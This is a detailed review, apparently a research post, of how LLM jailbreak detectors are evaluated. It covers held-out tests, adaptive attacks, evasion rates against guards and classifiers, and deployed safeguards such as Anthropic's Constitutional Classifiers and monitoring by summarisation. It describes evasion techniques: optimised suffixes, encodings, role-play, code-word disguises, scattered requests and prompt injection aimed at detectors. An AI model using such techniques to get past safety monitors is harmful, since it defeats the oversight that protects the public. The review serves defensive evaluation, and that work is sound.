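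False positives are a bigger concern. The accuracy and F1 scores for Llama-3 on XSTest imply that ALERT caught every jailbreak but flagged 7.7% of the harmless prompts, or about 3 out of 39. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, that rate would produce about 77 false alarms for every attack caught.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that changes the target model itself. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks. Adding GCG and hand-written jailbreaks to the training data raised this only to 96.6%.

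General language models used as detectors don't need attack examples either, but their instructions can matter as much as training data. Fomin gave Llama-3.1 8B four sets of instructions for finding prompt injections. The model caught between 11% and 93% of injections, depending on the set. With the set that gave the 93% rate, it also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

### Rankings and thresholds on real traffic

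*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes MTK, another detector built without jailbreak examples. It compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of known harmless and harmful prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested it again, along with three other detectors that read a model's internals, on twelve attack families. (AUROC is another name for AUC.)

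They first set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of tidy instructions. They then measured how many harmless prompts it flagged in ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users. The other columns show how many attacks MTK caught after they had reset the threshold using real messages:

| Target model | AUC | Real harmless prompts flagged, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, 5% target on real prompts | Attacks caught, 1% target on real prompts |
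|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

MTK had an AUC of 0.96, but at a 1% target it detected less than a fifth of the attacks on Llama-3. None of the other three detectors had an average detection rate above 42% on any model at that target.

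A detector can have a high AUC for an attack family and still miss nearly all of its prompts. If every prompt from one family scores higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts, the AUC for that family is 0.92. But a threshold that allows 5% false positives sits above the scores of 95% of harmless prompts, so the detector catches none of the attacks. Something close to this happened on Llama-3 with SAA, an attack that adds a template and a suffix to the request. MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of the prompts.

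The original SAA prompts all contained the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues made 850 new ones with different requests. MTK still caught only 0.7% of them on Llama-3, but it caught 96.9% without the suffix. The suffix hid requests that the detector could otherwise recognise, which shouldn't happen if a detector is independent of the framing.

Adding examples of the missing attack helped on some models and hurt on others. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, this raised SAA detection from 0.2% to 100% but lowered the average for the other attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Developers who add a new attack to a detector therefore have to retest it on the old ones.

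This comparison didn't include ALERT, which may do better. But ALERT's published accuracy comes from test sets that are half jailbreaks, and those might not reveal a similar weakness at low false positive rates.

### The missing test for summaries and keywords

No detector that classifies a prompt by its summary or harmful keywords appears to have a published test on attacks kept out of training. The 24,000 examples that Rahman and Harris held out come from the same collections as their training data, and their JailbreakBench test partly overlaps with that data.

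Two earlier studies ran similar tests. One of them, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, trained a summariser on persuasive prompts and tested it on 77 hand-written jailbreak templates aimed at Claude models. The summariser counteracted all of them. But this system gives the summary to the target model, so the result also depends on whether Claude refuses a plain harmful request.

SelfDefend trained its detectors on conversations from 2022 and then tested them on later attacks. But it didn't train a second version on those attacks, so we can't calculate how much detection drops when attacks are kept out of training.

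What should be withheld depends on the claim. Farzam and colleagues, whose detector looks for unusual framings, withheld goals and found only a small drop in most cases. Summary the Savior looks for goals, so the most important thing to withhold is the framing. A good experiment could work like this:

1. **Group the attacks.** Put close relatives such as role-play and privilege escalation together, so that one can't stand in for the other. The remaining groups could be persuasion, optimised suffixes, encoding, and requests split into pieces.
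2. **Train two full detectors for each group.** One gets examples of the group, and the other gets the same number of different prompts instead.
3. **Test both on new requests.** Put harmful requests that neither detector has seen into the withheld framing, and do the same with harmless ones.
4. **Use a realistic threshold.** Set both detectors to flag 1% of real harmless conversations.
5. **Repeat everything without the summary.** Fine-tune the same Llama-2 7B to give a verdict directly, and measure its drop too.

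In the second step, the withheld group has to be left out of the training data for the keyword extractor, the summariser and the classifier. Withholding it from the classifier alone would prove little, because the summariser could still have learned to recognise its framing.

For role-play, persuasion and suffixes, where the goal is usually in plain words, I'd count a drop of 5 points or more in the detection rate as evidence against the claim. A fall from 95% to 90% would double the number of missed attacks. With 500 independent test prompts for each detector, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. The prompts should come from many templates, because 500 copies of one template would provide much less evidence.

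The comparison with the direct verdict is just as important. If both designs lost 3 points, the summary wouldn't be making the detector any more independent of the attack. If both versions of the detector miss most encoded and split requests, the model probably can't work out their goal, and more training examples may not help.

Piet and colleagues' dataset could also be used to test detectors over time. Their ordinary classifier, trained once on the first month, fell from 99.8% to 94.5% by the end of the year. If a summary-based detector trained on the same month fell as much, the detector would be hard to call attack-independent.

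## Tests in which the attacker responds to the detector

Held-out attacks are new to a detector, but nobody wrote them to beat it. A determined attacker would send a prompt, see whether it got through, and change it if it didn't. The guard model Qwen3Guard flags 98.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. But when Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, gave an automated attacker up to 60 tries at each request, the attacker got disguised versions of 99.7% of them past the same guard.

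The theorems on filters show that such prompts can exist. Adaptive tests measure how hard they are to find.

### What makes an attacker strong

A low success rate in an adaptive test means little if the attacker was weak, and adaptive attackers vary a great deal.

Attackers with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. Attackers with white-box access have the detector's weights and can practise on their own copy without anyone noticing. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) describe an intermediate case in which the attacker has no weights but can tell which of several safeguards blocked a prompt. They write that Claude Opus 4 gave its users this information.

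It also matters whether the attacker sees a score or only a refusal. Suppose a detector blocks every prompt that scores above 0.5, and rewording a prompt lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.80. The detector blocks both versions, so an attacker who sees only refusals can't tell that the rewording helped, while one who sees the scores can.

More tries help any attacker, but they help an adaptive attacker more, because each new prompt can build on what the last one revealed.

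Finally, a prompt has to get past the detector and still draw a useful answer from the target model. Let D be the share of the attacker's prompts that pass the detector, and M the share that would get a harmful answer from the unprotected target. The share J that do both must lie in the range

max(0, D + M − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(D, M).

If D is 50% and M is 60%, J could be anything from 10% to 50%. A study that tests only the detector measures only D, and some of the prompts it counts as successes may no longer produce anything useful to the attacker.

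An attacker who knows about the detector can always fall back on the original attack, so an adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as the original did. If it succeeds less often, the researchers probably haven't tested the detector hard enough to find its weak point.

### Where an attacker could aim at Summary the Savior

Rahman and Harris report no adaptive test. An attacker who could respond to Summary the Savior would have four parts to aim at:

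- **The extractor** might miss the harmful keywords. That may not be enough by itself, because the summariser also receives the whole prompt.
- **The summariser** might leave out the goal or describe it as harmless. This would be the most serious failure, since the classifier receives nothing but the summary.
- **The classifier** counts words, so an accurate summary could still get the wrong label because of how it is phrased. The attacker can influence that phrasing only indirectly.
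- **The caution** might fail to restrain the target model. The attacker then needs only an ambiguous label, which should be easier to get than a harmless one.

The caution may be the weakest of these when the target has little safety training. Every successful PAIR prompt on Vicuna had been labeled ambiguous, although PAIR did not optimize for that label.

Nobody appears to have measured how often such attacks would succeed. The closest evidence comes from other detectors designed to identify a prompt's goal.

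### SelfDefend under attack

Wang, Wu and colleagues attacked SelfDefend in several ways. They first ran three automated attacks against the whole system, so that the attacks could respond to its refusals. The three were PAIR, its relative TAP, and LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates hand-written templates.

The baseline is SelfDefend's main test, which used prompts that the same attacks had produced without SelfDefend in place. When the attacks could respond to the detector, the success rate, averaged over the three attacks and three target models (GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral), rose from 12% to 17% for the detector that quotes the harmful part of a prompt and from 11% to 15% for the detector that states the user's intent.

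Responding to the detector therefore helped the attacks only a little, perhaps because they are general-purpose and have no special means of dealing with a detector. Wang, Wu and colleagues also don't report the number of tries the rates are based on.

The same test compares SelfDefend's detectors with ordinary guard models in the same position. With GPT-3.5 included as a fourth target, the average attack success rate was 35% against Llama Guard, which has the same base model as SelfDefend's detectors. It was 20% against the newer Llama Guard 3, 17% against the quoting detector and 16% against the intent detector. Looking for the prompt's goal may have helped, but the success rates against SelfDefend's detectors were only 3 to 4 percentage points lower than against Llama Guard 3.

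In a harder test, the attacker worked on the target and the detector separately and then tried to beat both with a single prompt. The target was Llama-2 7B, and GCG had access to the weights of both models. The table shows how often the prompts worked on the target alone and on the whole system:

| Attack | Target alone | With the quoting detector | Target alone | With the intent detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
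| GCG | 43% | 32% | 47% | 4% |
| RLbreaker | 100% | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 76% | 11% | 76% | 1% |

(The target's own rates differ between the two halves because the attacker made new prompts for each detector. RLbreaker uses reinforcement learning to guide its search.)

Against GCG, the intent detector stopped more than nine in ten of the prompts that worked on the target model, while the quoting detector stopped only about a quarter.

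Wang, Wu and colleagues then attacked the detectors alone, without requiring an answer from any target. GCG got past SelfDefend's quoting detector 8% of the time, its intent detector 9% and Llama Guard 100%. RLbreaker never got past either SelfDefend detector but got past Llama Guard 74% of the time.

GCG's 8% success rate against the detector alone is hard to reconcile with the previous test. Every success there also required evading the quoting detector, so GCG must have evaded it at least 32% of the time while also attacking the target. It should have done at least as well with only the detector to evade. The attack on the detector alone was evidently far from the best possible, and RLbreaker's rates may be low for a similar reason.

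The tests of the intent detector have a different gap. They used only attacks designed to make the detector state the harmful goal correctly but still answer "No." None were designed to make it misstate the goal, which would be a more worrying failure for this kind of detector.

The last test used prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text in the prompt to distract the detector from its instructions. The attacker could read the detector's output and used JailbreakBench's 100 plain harmful requests. The quoting detector answered "No" for 21% of these requests, and the intent detector did so for 17%.

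These rates are high for plain requests, which should be easy to detect, although Wang, Wu and colleagues consider them low. However, the target would probably have refused many of the prompts that the detector missed. The result is also relevant to Summary the Savior, whose summariser processes the attacker's full text in the same way.

### An attack on SENTINEL's search for the goal

SENTINEL finds the goal by matching parts of the prompt with parts of the answer. Chen and colleagues tested on Vicuna whether an attacker could disrupt that matching. The attacker had the target's weights and could directly alter the numbers that represent 20 tokens, which is more freedom than someone typing a prompt has.

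One version of the attack only tried to make the model begin its answer in a compliant tone. The other also tried to keep the answer on the harmful topic. The table compares their success rates with those of the original attacks:

| Attack | Original prompts | Adaptive, compliant opening only | Adaptive, also on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| AutoDAN | 2.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
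| GPT-Fuzz | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

The first version disrupted the search for the goal. The probability that SENTINEL scored a word from the goal above a word from the framing fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, worse than guessing. But the answers often drifted off topic or turned into gibberish, so the attacker gained little. When the attacker kept the answer on topic, the probability returned to at least 0.95.

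This is some of the best evidence for the idea behind goal-seeking detectors, that an attacker who hides the goal from the detector tends to hide it from the target too. The evidence applies most directly to SENTINEL, which can use both the prompt and the answer.

However, the test isn't strong enough to show that SENTINEL is secure. Both adaptive versions of GCG did worse than the original. They also targeted only the matching step, not the harmfulness score used to decide whether to block a prompt.

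Chen and colleagues chose two further attacks because they might expose weaknesses in SENTINEL. RADICAL mixes a harmful request with harmless ones, and DSA breaks the request into fragments. Across four target models, RADICAL succeeded 16% to 68% of the time without SENTINEL and at most 3% of the time with it. DSA's success rate fell from 12–17% to at most 5%. DSA had little success even without SENTINEL because the models often couldn't piece the request together.

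These are useful tests of difficult prompts, but they aren't adaptive, since neither attack responded to SENTINEL. The four models also rejected more of OR-Bench's harmless but sensitive questions with SENTINEL running, 21% to 34% compared with 2% to 16% without it.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports a more demanding test of MTK, the detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful prompts. In this test, the attacker knows everything about the target and the detector, including the weights. MTK's developers adapted GCG separately to MTK and to four earlier detectors that also use a model's internals. At the thresholds used, each detector flagged about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts.

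The results on Llama-2 show how little a fixed test can reveal:

| Detector | Original GCG prompts caught | Adapted prompts caught | Estimated share that jailbreak the target undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

On Vicuna, the four earlier detectors caught none of the adapted prompts, while MTK caught 85%.

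The researchers calculated the last column by multiplying the share of prompts that jailbreak the target by the share that the detector misses, which is correct only if the two are independent. For MTK on Llama-2, 72% of the prompts jailbroke the target and 24% went undetected, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. On Vicuna, the reported figure is 13%, and the possible range is 3% to 15%.

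MTK is also harder to attack with this method because it ranks its reference prompts by how close they are to the new prompt, and an attacker can't compute gradients through a ranking. The developers therefore had the attacker optimise against three approximations of MTK. Each attack ran for 1,000 rounds at nine settings of the balance between jailbreaking the target and evading the detector.

No combination had an estimated success rate above 19%, and the average was 7%. At one extreme, MTK caught only 29% of the prompts, but just 21% of them jailbroke the target. SENTINEL's test showed the same trade-off.

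A real attacker could try all 27 combinations on the same request. If each independently had a 7% chance of working, at least one would work about 86% of the time. The combinations surely overlap a great deal, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 19%.

The attacker also never searched by trying prompts and checking MTK's score, which would have avoided the problem with gradients. MTK probably has weaknesses that this test didn't find, since it missed nearly all of the SAA prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues tried on Llama-3, even though nobody had adapted those prompts to MTK.

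### A guarantee against small changes

Another way to deal with adaptive attackers is to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the detector's verdict. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, tries this for detectors that process a prompt one token at a time. The simplest version keeps a running state xₜ, a list of numbers that it updates with each token:

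xₜ = A·xₜ₋₁ + B·uₜ.

Here uₜ is the list of numbers that represents the new token, and A and B are tables of learned weights. Suppose an attacker can shift every number in uₜ by at most δ. B passes the shift into the state, and A carries it to all later steps.

Let ‖A‖ be the largest total of absolute weights in any row of A, and define ‖B‖ in the same way. If ‖A‖ is below 1, old errors shrink at every step, and the error in any number in the state never exceeds

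δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖),

however long the prompt is. With δ = 0.001, ‖B‖ = 2 and ‖A‖ = 0.9, the limit is 0.02. If ‖A‖ is above 1, errors can grow instead. At 1.091, the value for a model that Thapliyal trained without the constraint, a shift in the first token could grow about 260-fold over 64 steps.

If even the largest possible error can't push the final score across the threshold, no attack within the limit can change the verdict. Thapliyal tested this on a small classifier for toxic comments. At δ = 0.0001, the constraint raised the share of correct verdicts with this guarantee from 41% to 59%. A typical typing mistake causes a larger shift than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover a misspelt word, let alone a new framing.

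The proof applies only to this simple classifier. Thapliyal's jailbreak detector uses the same idea in a more complicated network. It caught every prompt from six fixed attack families, although its training data included JailbreakBench's own harmful goals. The adaptive tests on plain harmful requests gave wildly different results:

| What the attacker could change | What it could see | Steps | Requests that evaded the detector |
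|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers representing the tokens, slightly | Gradients | 100 | 0 of 20 |
| Whole tokens | Score | 10 | 28 of 30 |
| Whole tokens | Weights and gradients | 10 | 30 of 30 |

The first test alone would have made the detector look extremely robust, because it limited the changes so tightly that the average score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675. The attacker needed to get it below zero.

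The attacker that saw only scores did almost as well as the one with the weights. For a request of 20 tokens, though, its ten steps would take about 350 queries, which a service might notice.

Neither of the stronger attackers got any role-play or similar template past the detector. Thapliyal suggests that the harmful signal in these longer prompts is spread over many words. Ten changes also affect a much smaller part of a long prompt, so allowing more changes might have produced a different result.

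These rates measure only the detector's performance. Thapliyal measured how similar the changed requests were to the originals but didn't check whether a target model would still answer them usefully.

The detector was also very strict in these tests, wrongly flagging 56% of the harder harmless prompts. Raising the threshold cut that to 1%, and the detector still caught 99% of the fixed attacks. But with a higher threshold, an attacker would not need to lower a prompt's score as much to avoid detection, so the detector would probably do worse against adaptive attacks.

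### Attackers from outside

Developers who attack their own detector may stop too early, so tests by other people are valuable. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. McKenzie and colleagues attacked a system that filtered both prompts and answers, and succeeded on 71% of a set of very dangerous requests, compared with 0% for the best non-adaptive attack. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that people who could spread an attack over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences whose developers had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks.

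The filters that McKenzie and colleagues attacked refused 15% of harmless queries, more than most services could accept, so excessive leniency doesn't explain the 71%. The human attacks are older and involved defences from 2024, but any detector that checks one message at a time still has the problem they exposed.

These results don't establish the attack success rate against Summary the Savior. But the zeros in its main test are weak evidence of how it would perform against adaptive attackers, because other defences with similar zeros have failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

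### What retraining buys

Defenders can respond too, most obviously by training the detector on attacks that got through. *Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with Few Examples* reports that retraining a prompt classifier on one example of each attack cut success rates more than 240-fold for those attacks and 15-fold for new variations on them. An attack that had succeeded 60% of the time would then succeed about 0.25% of the time, and its variations about 4%. This retraining needs very little data, but someone has to notice the attack before the detector can be trained on it.

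Qi and colleagues automate the whole cycle of attack and retraining. Their attacker collects and combines ways of disguising a request, and keeps those that work. Their guard, which starts as a copy of Qwen3Guard, trains on the results for 20 rounds of 500 prompts each.

In each round, 50 of the 500 prompts are harmful. Half of the harmless ones carry the same kinds of disguise as the attacks, so the guard can't learn to treat a disguise alone as a sign of harm. The finished guard allowed 80% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, but only 59% when the researchers left the disguised harmless prompts out of training. This suggests that training can teach a guard to disregard the framing, even without a separate summary.

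On nine fixed test sets, the finished guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. A guard trained on a fixed collection of prompts from the final attacker caught 89.6%, so the repeated exchange between attacker and guard added about five percentage points.

Qi and colleagues also kept some attack families out of training. The share of prompts from these families that got past the guard fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end. This is real progress against unfamiliar attacks, but nobody had adapted the prompts to the guard, and some still got through.

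Retraining also protects best against the attacker that supplied the training data. Qi and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests against models from two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, even though developers had trained those models against other evolving attackers. Qi and colleagues conclude that attacks keep getting ahead of defences, so a guard needs continual updates.

### Rate limits, bans and secrecy

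A service can also limit how many prompts a user sends, or close the accounts of people who keep triggering the detector. The value of this depends on how many tries an attack needs. Qi and colleagues report the average number of queries per HarmBench request, counting every failure as 60. Removing the failures gives the average for a successful attack:

| What the attacker had to get past | Success within 60 tries | Average queries per success |
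|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 99.7% | 2.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, another guard model | 99.2% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.7% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2% | 19 |

Closing an account after ten blocked prompts would interrupt many of the attacks on the two large models but very few of those on the guards. An attacker who had to get the same prompt past both a guard and a model would presumably need more tries, but Qi and colleagues tested the guards and models separately.

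Their attacker also remembers what worked on earlier requests, so it would lose little by switching to a new account. None of these studies measures how much account bans slow down real attackers, who may find new accounts cheap or may fear being identified.

Limiting queries does not stop an attacker from practising on another system. Anyone can download Qwen3Guard and test prompts on it privately, which is an argument for keeping a service's detector secret. McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence that secrecy makes attacks less successful but does not prevent them. An attack developed by querying the real system succeeded 71% of the time, while one developed entirely on a substitute succeeded on the real system 33% of the time. The two attacks differed in other ways too, so secrecy may not account for the whole difference.

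Hiding only the weights may achieve much less. Thapliyal's attacker evaded the detector for 93% of requests using only its scores, so a service should at least hide the scores. It could also avoid revealing which safeguard blocked a prompt. SelfDefend's refusals instead quote the words that the detector flagged, which helps both honest users and attackers rephrase their prompts.

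## What detectors in service have shown

A company that runs a detector in a real product sees ordinary traffic and prompts from people who actually want the harmful answer. But it usually has no control group. It may find few attacks because few people tried, or because the detector missed them. The company also decides which results to publish.

A company that runs a detector can measure the share of traffic it flags, but rarely knows how many prompts are attacks or what share of those attacks the detector catches. A flag rate of 0.05% means the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but it doesn't show how many attacks were missed. If the detector flags 500 prompts out of a million, they could all be attacks, or they could all be false alarms while every attack got through.

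Companies partly fill this gap with red-teaming programmes, where they invite people to attack the system, often for money, and count the successes.

### Summarising the summaries

The detector in service most similar to Summary the Savior comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company monitors the feature for misuse.

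A request to click a button on a website might come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. One such request doesn't show which it is, but a few hundred from the same user might. The system therefore works in stages:

1. **Summarise each interaction.** A language model reduces the prompt and Claude's response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used.
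2. **Summarise the summaries.** Hundreds of these fit into a single prompt. The model uses them to write a report, typically on one user, that breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. **Assign a harm tier.** The model's instructions define several levels of harm, with examples, and it adds a level to its summary.
4. **Send the worst cases to people.** A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

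Like Rahman and Harris, Sumers and colleagues have a model write a summary and a verdict together. But their model also receives Claude's response, and a person checks the original text before Anthropic acts.

Sumers and colleagues also tested whether the summaries are right, which Rahman and Harris didn't. Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original interactions, taken from both real use and internal red-teaming. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. This is encouraging for classifying summaries, but most of the sampled interactions may have been easy to summarise, and the figures don't measure how often a determined attacker could mislead the summariser. Sumers and colleagues keep the summariser's exact instructions secret to make such attacks harder.

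The summariser also has instructions to flag obvious harm that its list doesn't mention, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives this way. Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. It may have missed worse behaviour. Sumers and colleagues compared the harm labels with the reviewers' decisions but don't report the error rates.

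### Why review can tolerate more errors

An operator with enough reviewers can set a lower threshold for a detector that only selects cases for review than for one that blocks prompts automatically. A false alarm in review mostly takes up the reviewer's time, rather than denying a user an answer.

Missed attacks also matter less if the attacker keeps trying. Suppose a summariser recognises only 20% of a user's harmful requests. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it recognises at least one of 20 harmful requests is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Extra attempts therefore give a reviewer more evidence, although they would help the attacker get past a filter. The mistakes won't be fully independent, because a jailbreak that misleads the summariser once will probably do so again.

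Review across many requests can also catch the mosaic attacks that defeat any single-prompt detector, provided that the pieces come from one account.

One drawback is that the user already has the answer. A ban can still stop a spammer from sending more advertisements, but it can't take back weapon instructions that someone has already obtained. Review also requires the company to keep users' conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, have to accept 30 days of data retention.

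### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic therefore blocks harmful answers about weapons as they appear. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with two detectors, neither of which writes a summary. One reads the full prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high.

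The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models use it to generate training examples, which the researchers then translate, paraphrase and rewrite in the style of known jailbreaks. The training therefore draws on known attacks, even though the rules define harm by content.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 of them took an active part. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of the effort is 4,720 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though some participants did extract harmful information. Those partial results would have counted as successes on a benchmark, so the outcome isn't comparable with an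 attack success rate of 0%.

In one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak, the detector had flagged the answers, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the detector alone would not find a fault like this.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A cheaper version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

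Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days, but by the end four people had passed all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The most successful strategies included encodings, role-play, innocent substitutes for harmful words, and prompt injection. All of these were familiar, so the classifiers failed against new variations on old attacks.

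An automatic grader told the attackers whether an answer was detailed enough, an advantage that criminals lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in service it could have retrained them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Further attacks exposed a gap between the two detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a request past the prompt detector by scattering pieces of it through a long harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", and the answer detector could not identify what the words stood for.

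Their solution is an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer alongside the prompt. The code words are easier to recognise beside the prompt that introduced them, and a scattered request often becomes visible when the model starts putting it back together. SENTINEL uses the answer for much the same reason.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by the number of serious breaks red-teamers found. A break counts as serious if one method gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

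| System | Red-team attempts | Serious breaks | Compute cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer detectors | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version looks almost four times as secure as the first, but that comparison rests on very few serious breaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 breaks where the first system's rate would predict about 19, which is stronger evidence of improvement. But the prizes, some of the questions and the guarded models also changed between tests.

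The final version is so cheap because its first check reuses the guarded model's own activations. A linear probe takes these numbers, ψ, and computes a weighted sum,

z_probe = w·ψ + b,

where a higher score means a more suspicious exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the system decides those cases by

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

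Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but many harmful conversations start innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. A low score on the innocent opening of a harmful conversation then adds little to the training loss, but a confident false alarm adds a lot.

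In a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on it, the final version flagged 0.05% of a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system. That is correct relative to the 0.38% published in 2025, but the drop is only 32% relative to the 0.073% in the table, and the two intermediate versions flagged less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is low enough for a large service and well below the false positive rates of most guards in earlier sections. The rate is low partly because these classifiers look only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector for every kind of harm would face far more borderline requests.

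Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme found none in the earlier two-stage version either, but a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so a bounty may find nothing simply because it didn't attract the right attackers.

The researchers also measured how much disguising a request degrades the target model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Under two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. This supports the argument that hiding a goal from the detector also makes the task harder for the target model. But accuracy fell much less under one attack than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers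 can find others that reduce it less.

### A bypass with consequences

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers to detect cyberattacks. Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The US government then imposed export controls on Fable 5, three days after its release, and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1.

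In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic plays down the reported bypass because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. This is a good result against one known method, but it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new methods.

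Anthropic also sets these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because a minor jailbreak may then unlock only something that was safe anyway. In a follow-up, Anthropic acknowledges that whether much security work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A better summary of the prompt wouldn't supply that information.

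Fable 5 hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user, rather than blocking the requests or relying on a caution. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a digest of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), reports that Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of interactions. This is an attractive compromise for ambiguous prompts, because honest users still get help and attackers get less of it.

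### Summaries in the latest safeguard reports

Recent reports describe extensive monitoring across conversations but don't make clear how much of it uses summaries. Sumers and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was extending their summary-based monitoring to cyberattacks and weapons. The documents on Fable 5 mention offline monitoring and retrospective analysis of misuse patterns but don't name the method.

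OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, with trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection. OpenAI gave the safeguards more context from other conversations and widened its monitoring of high-risk users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such safeguard, "safety context", as combining safety signals across conversations. Those signals could be written summaries, but they could also be scores or labels.

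The security company NeuralTrust describes a two-step check for the previous generation, GPT-5.6. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then judges the response. The reasoning model has to work out what is happening in the conversation, which is similar to stating the user's intent, but it outputs a decision about policy.

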